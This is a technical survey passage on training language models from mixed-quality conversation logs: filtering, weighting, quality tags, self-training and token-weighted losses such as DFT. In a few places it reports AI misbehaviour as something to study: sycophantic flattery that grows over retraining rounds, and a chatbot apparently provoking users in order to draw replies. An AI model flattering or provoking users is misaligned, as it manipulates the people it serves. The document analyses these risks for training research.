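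Much of the fall in the WildFeedback test therefore probably came from the age and style of the source models. A comparison by Liu and colleagues also suggests that users' complaints were a smaller factor. They had a newer model answer WildChat prompts from scratch, and a reward model scored the new answer above the logged one 88% of the time on a random sample and about 90% of the time on prompts whose logged response had drawn criticism. The reward model may itself be biased towards newer styles, however.

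Some developers now keep the prompts from old logs and replace the responses. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the open model's developers added more WildChat prompts to its SFT data and replaced completions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones by GPT-4.1.

### Why similar logs once helped

In 2023, fine-tuning on similar data produced Vicuna, one of the best open chatbots of its time. Its developers started with LLaMA, a pretrained model from Meta, and trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Zhao and colleagues later fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on WildChat for three epochs. Their model, WildLlama, did slightly better than Vicuna in a comparison judged by GPT-4, losing to it on only 20% of the questions. Both had lower win rates than Llama-2 Chat, Meta's assistant version of Llama 2, whose training had also included human feedback.

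These models had been pretrained but not trained to act as assistants, so even a mediocre reply from GPT-3.5 was better than their own. Qwen3-4B, however, already gave better answers than many of those in the log.

Suppose a learner gives bad responses to some kind of prompt at a rate $b$, and the log contains them at a rate $e$. By the mixture result, SFT moves the learner's rate from $b$ towards $e$, so it helps if $e < b$ and hurts if $e > b$. A log with 30% bad responses would improve a model that is wrong 60% of the time and harm one that is wrong 10% of the time. The same log can also make a single model better at tax law, if the model is often wrong about it, and worse at coding, if the model is rarely wrong there.

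The benefit of imitating logged responses should also shrink as the learner's ability approaches that of the model that wrote them. Feuer and Hegde trained on 100,000, 250,000 and 500,000 conversations from each of four sources. The gains from WildChat's original responses, mostly by GPT-3.5, levelled off early, while those from three newer sources kept growing. Developers can partly avoid this problem by separating strong sources from weak ones, as OpenChat did with shared conversations.

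### A model trained on its own logs

A company that runs an assistant may want to train it on the assistant's own conversations, so that the training responses match the model in style and ability. If the model being trained generated the responses at temperature 1, and nobody has selected among them, the first training step has no effect on average.

To see why, take a prompt $x$ and average the gradient of the log-probability over all the responses $y$ that the model might give, each weighted by its probability:

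$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The derivative of the log probability has the probability in its denominator, which cancels the weight. This leaves the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1.

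Suppose the model gives a good response 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, and treat each response as a single token. By the gradient in the first section, each good response in the log raises the good response's score by 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and each bad one lowers it by 0.7. Bad responses are less frequent but each changes the score more, so the average change is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

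In general, if response $k$ appears in the log with frequency $q_k$ and the model gives it with probability $p_k$, the average push on its score is $q_k - p_k$. Training therefore causes systematic change only when the log's frequencies differ from the model's probabilities, and selecting responses is one way to create such a difference. If a developer removes half of the bad responses in the example, the log becomes 82% good, and the average push on the good response is +0.12.

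Selection can also make the model worse. Suppose 30% of the logged responses are bad, and a developer keeps only the responses that drew feedback. If half of the bad responses drew feedback but only a tenth of the good ones did, bad responses make up 68% of what remains, and the push on the bad response is +0.38. WildFeedback was selected in roughly this way. For plain SFT, an unfiltered sample of a model's own log would be safer than one enriched with complaints.

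The update is zero only on average, and only for the first step. After that step, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the log, and further training on a large log pulls it back towards that earlier model. Random variation in the responses has more effect in a small log, especially one with a single response per prompt.

The effects of chance accumulate over several rounds of sampling and retraining. If each round samples ten responses to a prompt and fits their proportions exactly, the share of good responses might go from 70% to 80% in one round and to 60% in the next, but once it reaches 0% or 100% it can't change again. If many prompts start at 70% and don't influence each other, about 70% of them end up with only good responses and 30% with only bad ones. Average quality is about the same as before, but the model no longer varies its responses to any given prompt.

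### Low temperature and repeated training

Many assistants don't sample at temperature 1, and this alone makes the frequencies of responses in the log differ from the model's probabilities. Sampling at a lower temperature over-represents common responses in the log, so training on it makes them even more common. The table shows the model's probabilities at temperature 1 for two hypothetical habits over repeated rounds. In each round, the model answers at temperature 0.5, and training then makes its probabilities match the log's frequencies exactly.

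| Completed rounds | Bad response starts at 30% | Bad response starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 60% |
| 1 | 16% | 69% |
| 2 | 3% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 96% |

Occasional arithmetic errors would nearly disappear, but a model that flattered most people who showed it a business plan would soon flatter almost all of them.

Another common setting, top-p sampling, has a similar effect. It samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 95%.

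Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, repeatedly trained Qwen3-1.7B on its own answers. In each round, the model answered the same 3,000 trivia questions at temperature 1 with a top-p threshold of 95%, then trained on those answers for two epochs. After five rounds, its accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions had hardly changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7%. Its entropy, a measure of how widely it spread its probability over different tokens, fell by 60% between the first and fifth sets of training answers, so the model had become more confident but not more accurate. Among the 20% of test answers it was most confident about, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

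Sumit and colleagues traced the loss of entropy to two departures from the zero-gradient case: using a top-p threshold and training on each answer twice. The model kept 79.5% of its entropy from one round to the next with the standard procedure, 85.6% without the threshold, and 94.4% when it trained on each answer once. With both changes, entropy stayed flat, though they tried this combination only once. In a single run, keeping the half of the answers that the model was most confident about reduced entropy faster than keeping a random half. Selection only helps if it favors better answers, and a model's confidence may just reflect what it already tends to write.

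Training on a copy's outputs is riskier than it may look. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) describes a test in which a base model trained on stronger models' solutions and then wrote new ones, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on those. The second model did much worse than the first. The zero-gradient argument doesn't apply here because the fresh copy hadn't written the solutions it trained on, and they were only the first model's imperfect imitations of the stronger models' solutions.

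### Improvement without choosing correct answers

Fine-tuning a model on its own outputs can improve it even when nobody checks whether those outputs are correct. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had each model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then fine-tuned it on those solutions without checking whether the programs worked. They removed only empty responses and one-line stubs. The share of problems that Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved at the first attempt on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. All six models tested improved, by 2.1 to 12.9 percentage points.

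This is compatible with the zero-gradient argument. The researchers changed the temperature and truncated the probabilities when they sampled the solutions, so the log differed systematically from the model. Truncation is a kind of selection that removes unlikely tokens without checking any answers. Changing only the original model's temperature during the test wasn't enough, since its best score was 43.5%.

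Zhang, Bai and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At some positions only one token is right, such as the name of a variable already defined, while at others several continuations could work, such as a loop or a recursive function. A low temperature avoids mistakes where only one token is right but restricts the choice where several could work, and a high temperature does the opposite. After fine-tuning on truncated samples, the model gave less probability to unlikely tokens and spread the rest more evenly over the plausible ones. It could then explore different approaches with less risk of writing a wrong variable name.

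Sampling at a temperature of 2 without truncation produced mostly nonsense. Training on these outputs still raised the score to 48.1%, even though about 62% of them contained no usable code, so correct programs can't have been the main source of the improvement. The gain depended on truncation during the test, which removed the unlikely tokens that training had left in place.

These results come from programming, where a model's unlikely tokens are often mistakes. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that making a model favour its likelier responses improves their true quality when likelihood and quality are correlated. Conversation logs will include many cases where a likely response is not a good one, such as when it repeats a popular misconception.

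## Filtering, weighting and conditioning on response quality

Selecting responses helps only if the selection favours good ones, which requires some information about quality. A quality label can be a user's thumbs-up, a grader's score or just the name of the model that wrote the response. Developers can use these labels for *filtering*, which drops the responses labelled bad, or for *weighting*, which keeps them but counts them less. A third use is *conditioning*, where developers train the model on every response with its label in the prompt, then use the label for good responses when prompting the trained model.

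### One loss for all three methods

All three methods are versions of a single loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,c)\sim D}\left[\,w(x,y)\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\,\right].$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $w(x,y)$ is the weight of a response and $c$ is the label text in the prompt. Plain SFT leaves $c$ empty and sets $w$ to 1 for every response. Filtering sets $w$ to 1 or 0, and weighting allows other values, such as 0.1 for a doubtful response. Conditioning can leave every weight at 1, because $c$ describes the response's quality.

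With weights, the loss is lowest when the model matches the data after each response's share is multiplied by its weight and the shares are rescaled to sum to 1. If 30% of the responses are bad and have a weight of 0.1, while the good ones have a weight of 1, the model gives bad responses 0.03/(0.70 + 0.03) ≈ 4% of the time.

Conditioning has the same optimum as filtering. Given a prompt with the "good" label, a model that matches the data produces the distribution of responses that had this label, which are the responses a filter would have kept. The two methods differ in practice because the conditioned model also trains on the rest of the data and may learn something useful from it.

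### Equal weights as equal rewards

Setting every weight to 1 amounts to giving every response the same reward. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show this by starting from the aim of reinforcement learning, which is to maximise the expected reward of the model's own responses. Let $p_D$ be the distribution of responses in the data and $R$ a reward that is never negative. If the model writes only responses that occur in the data, its expected reward is

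$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_D}\left[\frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_D(y)}\,R(y)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_D}\left[R(y)\log p_\theta(y)\right] + \text{constant}.$$

The inequality holds because $u \ge 1 + \log u$ for any positive $u$, where $u$ is the ratio of the two probabilities. The right-hand side is the negative of the weighted loss, with the reward as the weight. If the reward is 1 for responses that pass a filter and 0 for the others, maximizing it is SFT on filtered data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes ordinary SFT as the special case in which all positive rewards equal 1.

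If every response in mixed data gets a reward of 1, any model that writes only responses from the data already has the maximum expected reward, and the bound is highest for the model that copies the data exactly. A blog post, *SFT is bad RL*, objects that assuming a reward of 1 makes no sense when the true rewards are known to be different. *GFT* (2026) instead describes SFT as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for reproducing the recorded response exactly and 0 for anything else. A wrong answer in the data then gets a reward of 1, while a correct answer missing from the data gets 0.

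The bound is exact when the model matches the data and becomes looser as they diverge. If the model makes a good response twice as likely as the data does, the bound counts this as a factor of 1 + log 2 ≈ 1.69. If the model makes it ten times as likely, the factor is only about 3.3. SFT on filtered data therefore rewards the model only weakly for moving far from the source of the data. This makes training stable, but according to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* it also limits how much a model can improve without new responses collected from it.

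### Exponential weights

Many methods use $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the weight instead of the reward itself. This formula comes from maximising reward with a penalty for leaving the data distribution. The penalty is sensible because the labels cover only responses in the data, so nobody knows how good other responses would be. For a given prompt, the aim is to find the distribution $p$ that maximises

$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_D(y)},$$

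where $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The probabilities must add up to one, which calls for a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. Setting the derivative with respect to $p(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{p(y)}{p_D(y)} - \beta - \lambda = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_D(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The last step is to train the model to match $p^*$, using the ordinary cross-entropy:

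$$-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p_\theta(y) = -\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_D}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\log p_\theta(y)\right].$$

This is the weighted loss with $w = \exp(r/\beta)$. Methods usually leave out $Z$, which is the same for all responses to one prompt. Leaving it out gives prompts with better responses more weight in training but doesn't change the best distribution for each prompt.

Suppose good responses have a reward of 1, bad ones have a reward of 0, and 30% of the data is bad:

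| $\beta$ | Weight of a good response relative to a bad one | Bad responses at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 55 | 0.8% |
| Near 0 | Unlimited | 0% |

Plain SFT is at the top of this table and perfect filtering at the bottom. A small $\beta$ lets a few high-scoring responses dominate training, including any scored highly by mistake, so it is not always best, though it may look that way from the table.

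Choosing $\beta$ can be difficult. Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, compared nine versions of exponential weighting on simulated robots. One version scored highest on a walking task, at 4,509. With the same setting, it scored lowest on a hopping task, at 26, while the best version scored 3,622. They used a yes-or-no filter for their remaining experiments.

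### OpenChat

The clearest comparison of these methods on chat data is *OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on ShareGPT, a collection of about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations shared by users. GPT-4 wrote the responses in about 6,000 of these conversations, and GPT-3.5 wrote the rest. Individual responses had no ratings, so *OpenChat* used the source model as the quality label.

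They gave GPT-4 conversations a weight of 1 and GPT-3.5 conversations a weight of 0.1. They also tagged the source in the prompt by adding "GPT4" or "GPT3" to the speaker names. After training, they always used the GPT-4 tag. The table shows the average win rate against older OpenAI models on three benchmarks, as scored by a judge model.

| Training method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT on GPT-3.5 conversations only | 42.8 |
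| SFT on all conversations | 52.7 |
| Weights without the source tag | 60.5 |
| SFT on GPT-4 conversations only | 64.5 |
| Source tag without weights | 74.0 |
| Source tag and weights | 77.3 |

(The paper's separate scores for the GPT-4-only model average 67.9. One of them may be a misprint, since changing its 84.4 on one benchmark to 74.4 would give the reported 64.5.)

Dropping the GPT-3.5 conversations, which were 91% of the data, improved on plain SFT by almost 12 points, so they did harm when nothing distinguished them from the GPT-4 conversations. They helped when they were tagged. The model with the tag alone beat the GPT-4-only model by 9.5 points, although the two have the same optimum in theory. The GPT-3.5 conversations presumably taught the model things that apply to both sources, such as how to follow a long conversation and what kinds of request users make. A model has less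 chance to learn these from the 6,000 GPT-4 examples.

The tag mattered more than the weights because there were so many GPT-3.5 conversations. At a weight of 0.1, about 64,000 of them still count as much as 6,400 GPT-4 conversations, slightly more than the 6,000 GPT-4 conversations in the data. Training therefore pushes the model toward writing like GPT-3.5 about half the time, unless a tag lets it learn the two ways of responding separately.

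In theory, the weights should make no difference once the tag is present. All responses with the same tag have the same weight, and a constant weight doesn't change which distribution of responses best fits that tag's data. In practice, both sources update the same parameters, and the extra 3.3 points probably come from the weights giving GPT-4's responses more influence over them.

Wang and colleagues confirmed that the trained model used the tag, since its performance fell substantially when they tested it with the GPT-3.5 tag. They also plotted internal representations of conversations from the two sources, which were mixed together after plain SFT but clearly separate in OpenChat. This plot is weaker evidence, because they averaged the representations over all the tokens in each conversation, apparently including the tags.

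Some of the gain may reflect bias in the judging, since the main judge was GPT-4 and the tag makes the model write like GPT-4. Wang and colleagues also point out that Llama 2 was a pretrained model with much to learn from GPT-3.5. A current assistant would gain less from GPT-3.5's responses, for the reasons in the previous section. The labels were also crude, since a bad GPT-4 response got the same tag and full weight as a good one.

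### Quality tags during pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested the same methods at an earlier stage, when training 124-million-parameter models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. They trained separate models to avoid toxic text, avoid personal information, and follow a style guide for Python code. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code. For conditioning, they put a "good" or "bad" tag before each one, which worked much better than one tag for a whole document.

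The average toxicity score of the model's text was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with tags. The model trained with tags did about as well as the ordinary one on most language tests. Filtering also worked well and was the best method for Python style, but on two of the three goals it reduced general ability more than any other method, measured by how far the model's predictions differed from those of a much stronger model. Exponential weighting improved the text only slightly and reduced ability considerably. As in OpenChat, weighting improved the text much less than tags did.

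Using feedback from the start of pretraining also helped. Korbak and colleagues took models that had completed half or 90% of ordinary pretraining and used feedback only for the remainder. On personal information, where lower scores are better, the model trained with tags throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for the best model that got feedback for the second half and 0.0023 for the best one that got it only for the last tenth. These models were tiny, and even the last tenth of training is a far larger share than fine-tuning normally gets, so the size of the gap may differ in current assistants. Still, the result suggests that labels are more useful before a model has learned to imitate bad text than afterwards.

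A model trained with tags can still produce bad responses. Korbak and colleagues used another model to search for prompts that would draw out bad text. The tagged models got steadily worse over ten rounds of this search, though they usually remained much better than ordinary models. Conditioning also deliberately creates the kind of split that Dubiński and colleagues found, in which a model behaves well until a prompt resembles the bad part of its training data. Developers therefore need to test whether other cues in a prompt can override the "good" tag.

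A model trained with numerical labels can be asked for a score higher than any in its data. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) studied this with simulated robots. A simple network achieved the requested score up to roughly the best in its data, but its performance could collapse when the target was higher. This was worst when most of the data had low scores. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, stayed reliable, apparently by ignoring impossible targets, because it also became unreliable when the researchers merged the target with the rest of the input. Giving high-scoring examples more weight and adding a penalty for straying from the data improved the simple network's average performance by 18% and the transformer's by 8%. A developer with few excellent responses could likewise combine tags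 with weights, as OpenChat did.

### Imperfect filters

No real filter separates good responses from bad ones perfectly. Suppose 30% of the responses are bad, and a filter keeps 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The good responses it keeps make up 63% of the original dataset and the bad ones 6%, so the bad share falls from 30% to 6/69, or 8.7%.

The general rule is easiest to state in odds, the ratio of bad responses to good ones:

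$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{share of bad responses kept}}{\text{share of good responses kept}}.$$

For this filter the factor is 0.2/0.9 = 0.22, whatever the initial share of bad responses. On easy questions, where 5% of responses start out bad, 1.2% of the kept responses are bad. On hard questions, where 80% start out bad, the figure is 47%, and that assumes the filter is as accurate on hard questions as on easy ones, which is doubtful. The filter also keeps only 34% of the responses to the hard questions, compared with 87% for the easy ones. The filtered dataset therefore has proportionally fewer examples of the questions where the model most needs to improve.

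Filtering with a weak detector helps little. Suppose 30% of a dataset's responses are bad, and a detector catches 36% of them, with 61% of its flags correct. It then flags 17.7% of the dataset (10.8 points bad responses, 6.9 points good ones), and removing these lowers the bad share to about 23%. Liu and colleagues measured the 36% and 61% rates for GPT-4o-mini, but the 61% is too favorable here because most messages in their test contained feedback. The model flagged 46% of messages without feedback and only 36% of messages with it. A filter with those error rates would raise the bad share from 30% to about 34%.

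Imperfect labels affect conditioning in the same way. If 8.7% of the responses labeled good are actually bad, a model that matches the data will give bad responses 8.7% of the time when prompted for good ones.

### Random errors in the labels

*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) raises a different objection to filtering. When labels are noisy, some bad responses get good labels by luck, and a model trained on the filtered data learns to imitate them. Filtering also removes the similar responses with bad labels, which would have been evidence that this kind of response is risky.

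Suppose 60% of the comments in a dataset are harmless and 40% are borderline. Harmless comments always get a reward of 0, while borderline ones get 0 half the time and −10 the other half, depending on who rates them. Filtering out every comment with a negative reward leaves all the harmless ones and half of the borderline ones, so 25% of the remaining comments are borderline. A *value estimate*, which predicts the average reward for a kind of response, gives borderline comments −5 and harmless ones 0. A model that uses these estimates can avoid borderline comments altogether.

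Exponential weighting doesn't solve the problem if it uses individual labels, so the developer has to average the rewards before taking the exponential. With $\beta = 1$ and individual labels, a borderline comment with a favorable label has a weight of 1 and one with an unfavorable label has a weight of almost 0. The average is 0.5, the same as with the filter. If the developer averages the rewards first, every borderline comment has a weight of $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, and the borderline share falls from 25% to 0.4%.

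Snell and colleagues trained GPT-2 on four million Reddit comments. For filtering, they fine-tuned it only on comments with the best label. For their own method, they trained a second network to estimate the expected reward after each possible next token. Subtracting the average for that position gives a *token-level advantage*, which measures how much better or worse the token is than the usual choice. When the model writes, their method adds a multiple of each token's advantage to its score.

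The table shows the average reward of new comments. Toxicity scores range from −10 (worst) to 0 (best), and upvote scores range from 0 to 10. In the noisy version, the researchers randomly relabelled every moderately toxic comment as either harmless or very toxic.

| Method | Toxicity | Toxicity, noisy labels | Upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −3.51 | −3.48 | 4.87 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −0.74 | −1.61 | 7.06 |
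| Simpler value estimates | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.23 |
| Snell and colleagues' full method | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.83 |

Noise made filtered fine-tuning about twice as bad but did not affect the methods with value estimates. In the upvote results, the simpler value estimates, which predict the reward if the rest of the comment is typical of the data, did worse than filtering. The full method, which assumes that the model will go on to choose good tokens, did best.

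This robustness has drawbacks. The full method needs three networks in training and two in use, and it took about twice as long to train. Relying more strongly on the value estimates also made the comments less varied. Snell and colleagues asked people to compare comments from a weak and a strong setting, and in 282 of 289 cases people judged those from the weak setting more diverse.

Averaging also removes only random errors. If users reliably give flattery a thumbs-up, a value estimate will predict a high reward for it, and more data will only reduce the uncertainty of that prediction.

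### Labels that reward the wrong thing

Developers who infer a response's quality from what users do next are likely to make systematic errors. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested several such signals on 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta had released to the public. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict it from the conversation so far and the bot's message. They then had the chatbot write 20 candidate replies and chose the one the classifier scored highest. Fine-tuning the chatbot on the chosen replies, which they did not do, would teach it the same preferences.

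Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the chatbot's normal ones. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons the chosen replies won minus the percentage they lost. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to label whether replies were controversial or unfriendly, and its labels matched their own more than 90% of the time.

| Signal | Lead in ratings | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
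| None (normal replies) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User's reply has at least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| User's reply has at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User's reply is joyful and has at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting for longer user messages improved the ratings, but it also made replies more controversial or more unfriendly, depending on the length required. Selecting for whether the user replied at all, the simplest engagement signal, did the most harm and did not improve ratings. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have been provoking users into answering. Both signals can reward this, because an angry rebuttal counts as a reply and may be long.

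Selecting for joy halved the share of controversial replies and improved the ratings. But a chatbot can please people by avoiding serious subjects, and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that fewer controversial messages could mean less discussion of injustice or personal trouble. Selecting for joy also produced the highest share of insincere replies, 22.5% compared with 20% for the normal chatbot, though the difference is small. A developer filtering a deployment log therefore can't conclude from better average ratings alone that a label is safe to train on.

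### Weights that depend on the model's ability

A fixed weight also doesn't depend on what the model can already do. The previous section showed that the same log can improve a weak model and harm a strong one. *SFT is bad RL* recommends weighting each recorded response by its advantage, which here means its reward minus the reward the model would normally get on that prompt. The model would then imitate a mediocre response only while its own are worse.

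*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on problems with checkable answers. Before each update, the model answers the question twice, and a program computes the share of correct answers, $\hat p$. The demonstration then gets a weight of $1 - \hat p$, which is the advantage of a correct demonstration with a reward of 1. The demonstration therefore has no effect if both of the model's answers are right, and full weight if both are wrong.

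They trained small Qwen3 models on 10,000 maths questions with solutions by a much larger Qwen3 model. Plain SFT lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on maths problems from 56.4% to 52.2%, and its score on graduate-level science questions from 25.8% to 17.2%. With the new weights, the scores were 57.4% and 26.3%, so the weighting prevented these drops but improved little on the original model. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains on the model's own answers, reached 59.4% and 28.8%, using eight answers per question instead of two.

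The method depends on correct demonstrations, which Wen and colleagues tried to ensure by cleaning the dataset by hand. On mixed data, it could give full weight to a wrong demonstration. This would happen if the checking program used the demonstration's wrong answer as its key, because a model that solved the problem correctly would fail the check both times. With an independent answer key, the same model would pass and the demonstration would have no effect.

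Qin and Springenberg instead multiply each curated response's weight by the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under its original source, keeping that ratio within limits. This tightens the bound on expected reward. They report a score of 66.7% on the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult American maths competition, which was higher than SFT achieved on the same data.

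When another group tested the method in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), it raised a model's AIME score from 11.3% to 17.6% but lowered its instruction-following score from 73.9% to 43.9%. The method also requires the bad responses to be removed first. On an unfiltered log, it would give more weight to whatever the model was learning fastest, including the most common flaws in the logged responses.

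### Labels with more than one number

All these methods reduce the quality of a response to a single number or tag. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, argue that this discards most of what a learner could use, because a low score doesn't show what went wrong or how to correct it. They used a program to describe each action of a simulated robot in words, including the task's progress, whether the action was good and which way to move instead. They then trained a language model to predict these descriptions from actions, and penalised the robot's controller when its actions made the description of the expert's action less likely. Across eight tasks, this did better than earlier methods that relied on scores or weights.

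The descriptions came from hand-written rules about distances and grippers, and such rules have no obvious equivalent for a conversation about tax law. But users' follow-ups sometimes provide similar descriptions, as in the example about whether water is wet. There, a single low weight on the whole response would have counted against the correct "YES" as much as against the unwanted explanation.

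## Changing token weights without quality labels

A separate weight for each token could keep the "YES" and discount the explanation after it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed many ways to set such weights. Most need no quality labels, because they calculate the weights from the model's own probabilities. The researchers mainly wanted models to learn more from good data, usually worked solutions to maths problems. The same weights would be very useful on mixed data if they tended to be low for bad tokens.

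### Objections to equal weights

Even in a good response, some words matter more than others, and some are easy to replace. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "essentially", which could be replaced with "basically". A model that gives "essentially" a low probability has made no mistake, but the standard loss still pushes it hard towards that word.

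Researchers disagree about which tokens influence training too much, the ones the model already predicts well or the ones it predicts poorly, and the two views call for opposite weights. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that the many easy tokens outweigh the few that determine whether the reasoning is right. In *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, Wang and colleagues found that improbable tokens dominate the gradient. The formula in the first section supports Wang and colleagues when the model has already learned the easy tokens. A token with probability 0.99 gets a push of 0.01, so it takes 98 such tokens to match one token with probability 0.02.

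Another objection, raised in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, is that training on correct steps the model would rarely take by itself can interfere with later reinforcement learning. Giving more weight to steps the model was likely to reuse improved the final model's performance on logic puzzles and maths problems.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derived a method called Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning. The gradient of the expected reward in reinforcement learning, called the policy gradient, is

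$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

SFT uses a recorded response $y^*$ instead of the model's own. To put its gradient in the same form, write it as a sum over all possible responses in which only $y^*$ counts, then multiply and divide each term by the model's probability:

$$-\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x) = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

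The supervised fine-tuning gradient is a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for exactly matching the recorded response and an extra factor of one over the model's probability of writing that response. If the model would write the recorded response once in 50 attempts, the factor is 50.

Wu and colleagues blame this factor for SFT's poor generalization, because it has no upper limit for improbable responses. They cancel it by multiplying the loss by the probability. The probability of a whole response is usually tiny, so they do this for each token separately:

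$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{sg}(p_t)\log p_t, \qquad p_t = p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The "stop-gradient" operator sg makes training treat the multiplier as a constant. The gradient of $\log p_t$ is $\nabla p_t / p_t$, so the multiplier cancels the denominator and the loss's gradient is $-\nabla p_t$. DFT therefore maximises the probability of each recorded token, whereas SFT maximises its logarithm. Changing SFT to DFT takes one line of code.

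The derivation makes SFT look more unstable than it is. The factor of 50 only makes up for how rarely the model would write the response, and the push on a token's score under SFT is $1-p$, which is never more than 1. DFT changes the push to $p(1-p)$, which is largest for tokens the model finds about as likely as not:

| Probability of the recorded token | Push under SFT | Push under DFT |
|---|---|---|
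| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 maths problems with worked solutions from the NuminaMath-CoT dataset. The next table shows the average percentage of problems solved on five maths benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem at temperature 1.

| Model | Before | SFT | DFT |
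|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

DFT also helped on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. It raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 62.2% to 67.7%, while SFT lowered it to 54.9%.

Later comparisons were less favourable to DFT. In *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 3,000 maths examples, and it averaged 35.5% with DFT and 41.0% with SFT. On medical questions, Xie and colleagues got 38.6% from LLaMA-3.1-8B with DFT's rule and 47.4% with SFT. Wu and colleagues had warned that SFT might still be better for teaching facts. The reason, according to *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025), is that DFT suppresses an improbable token whether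 it is a quirk of style or dense biomedical content.

### The majority answer as the optimum

DFT also changes the mixture result. Take the earlier example, with one good and one bad response, a bad share of $e$ in the data, and a model that gives the bad response with probability $q$. Maximising the probability is the same as minimising one minus the probability, so the average loss is

$$L(q) = (1-e)\,q + e\,(1-q) = e + (1-2e)\,q.$$

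This is a straight line, lowest at $q=0$ if less than half of the data is bad and at $q=1$ if more than half is. If 30% of the responses are bad, the ideal model never gives a bad response, but if 60% are bad, it gives only bad ones. Plain SFT would instead reproduce the proportion in the data. DFT builds the effect of greedy decoding into training, and like greedy decoding, it relies on the most common answer being a good one.

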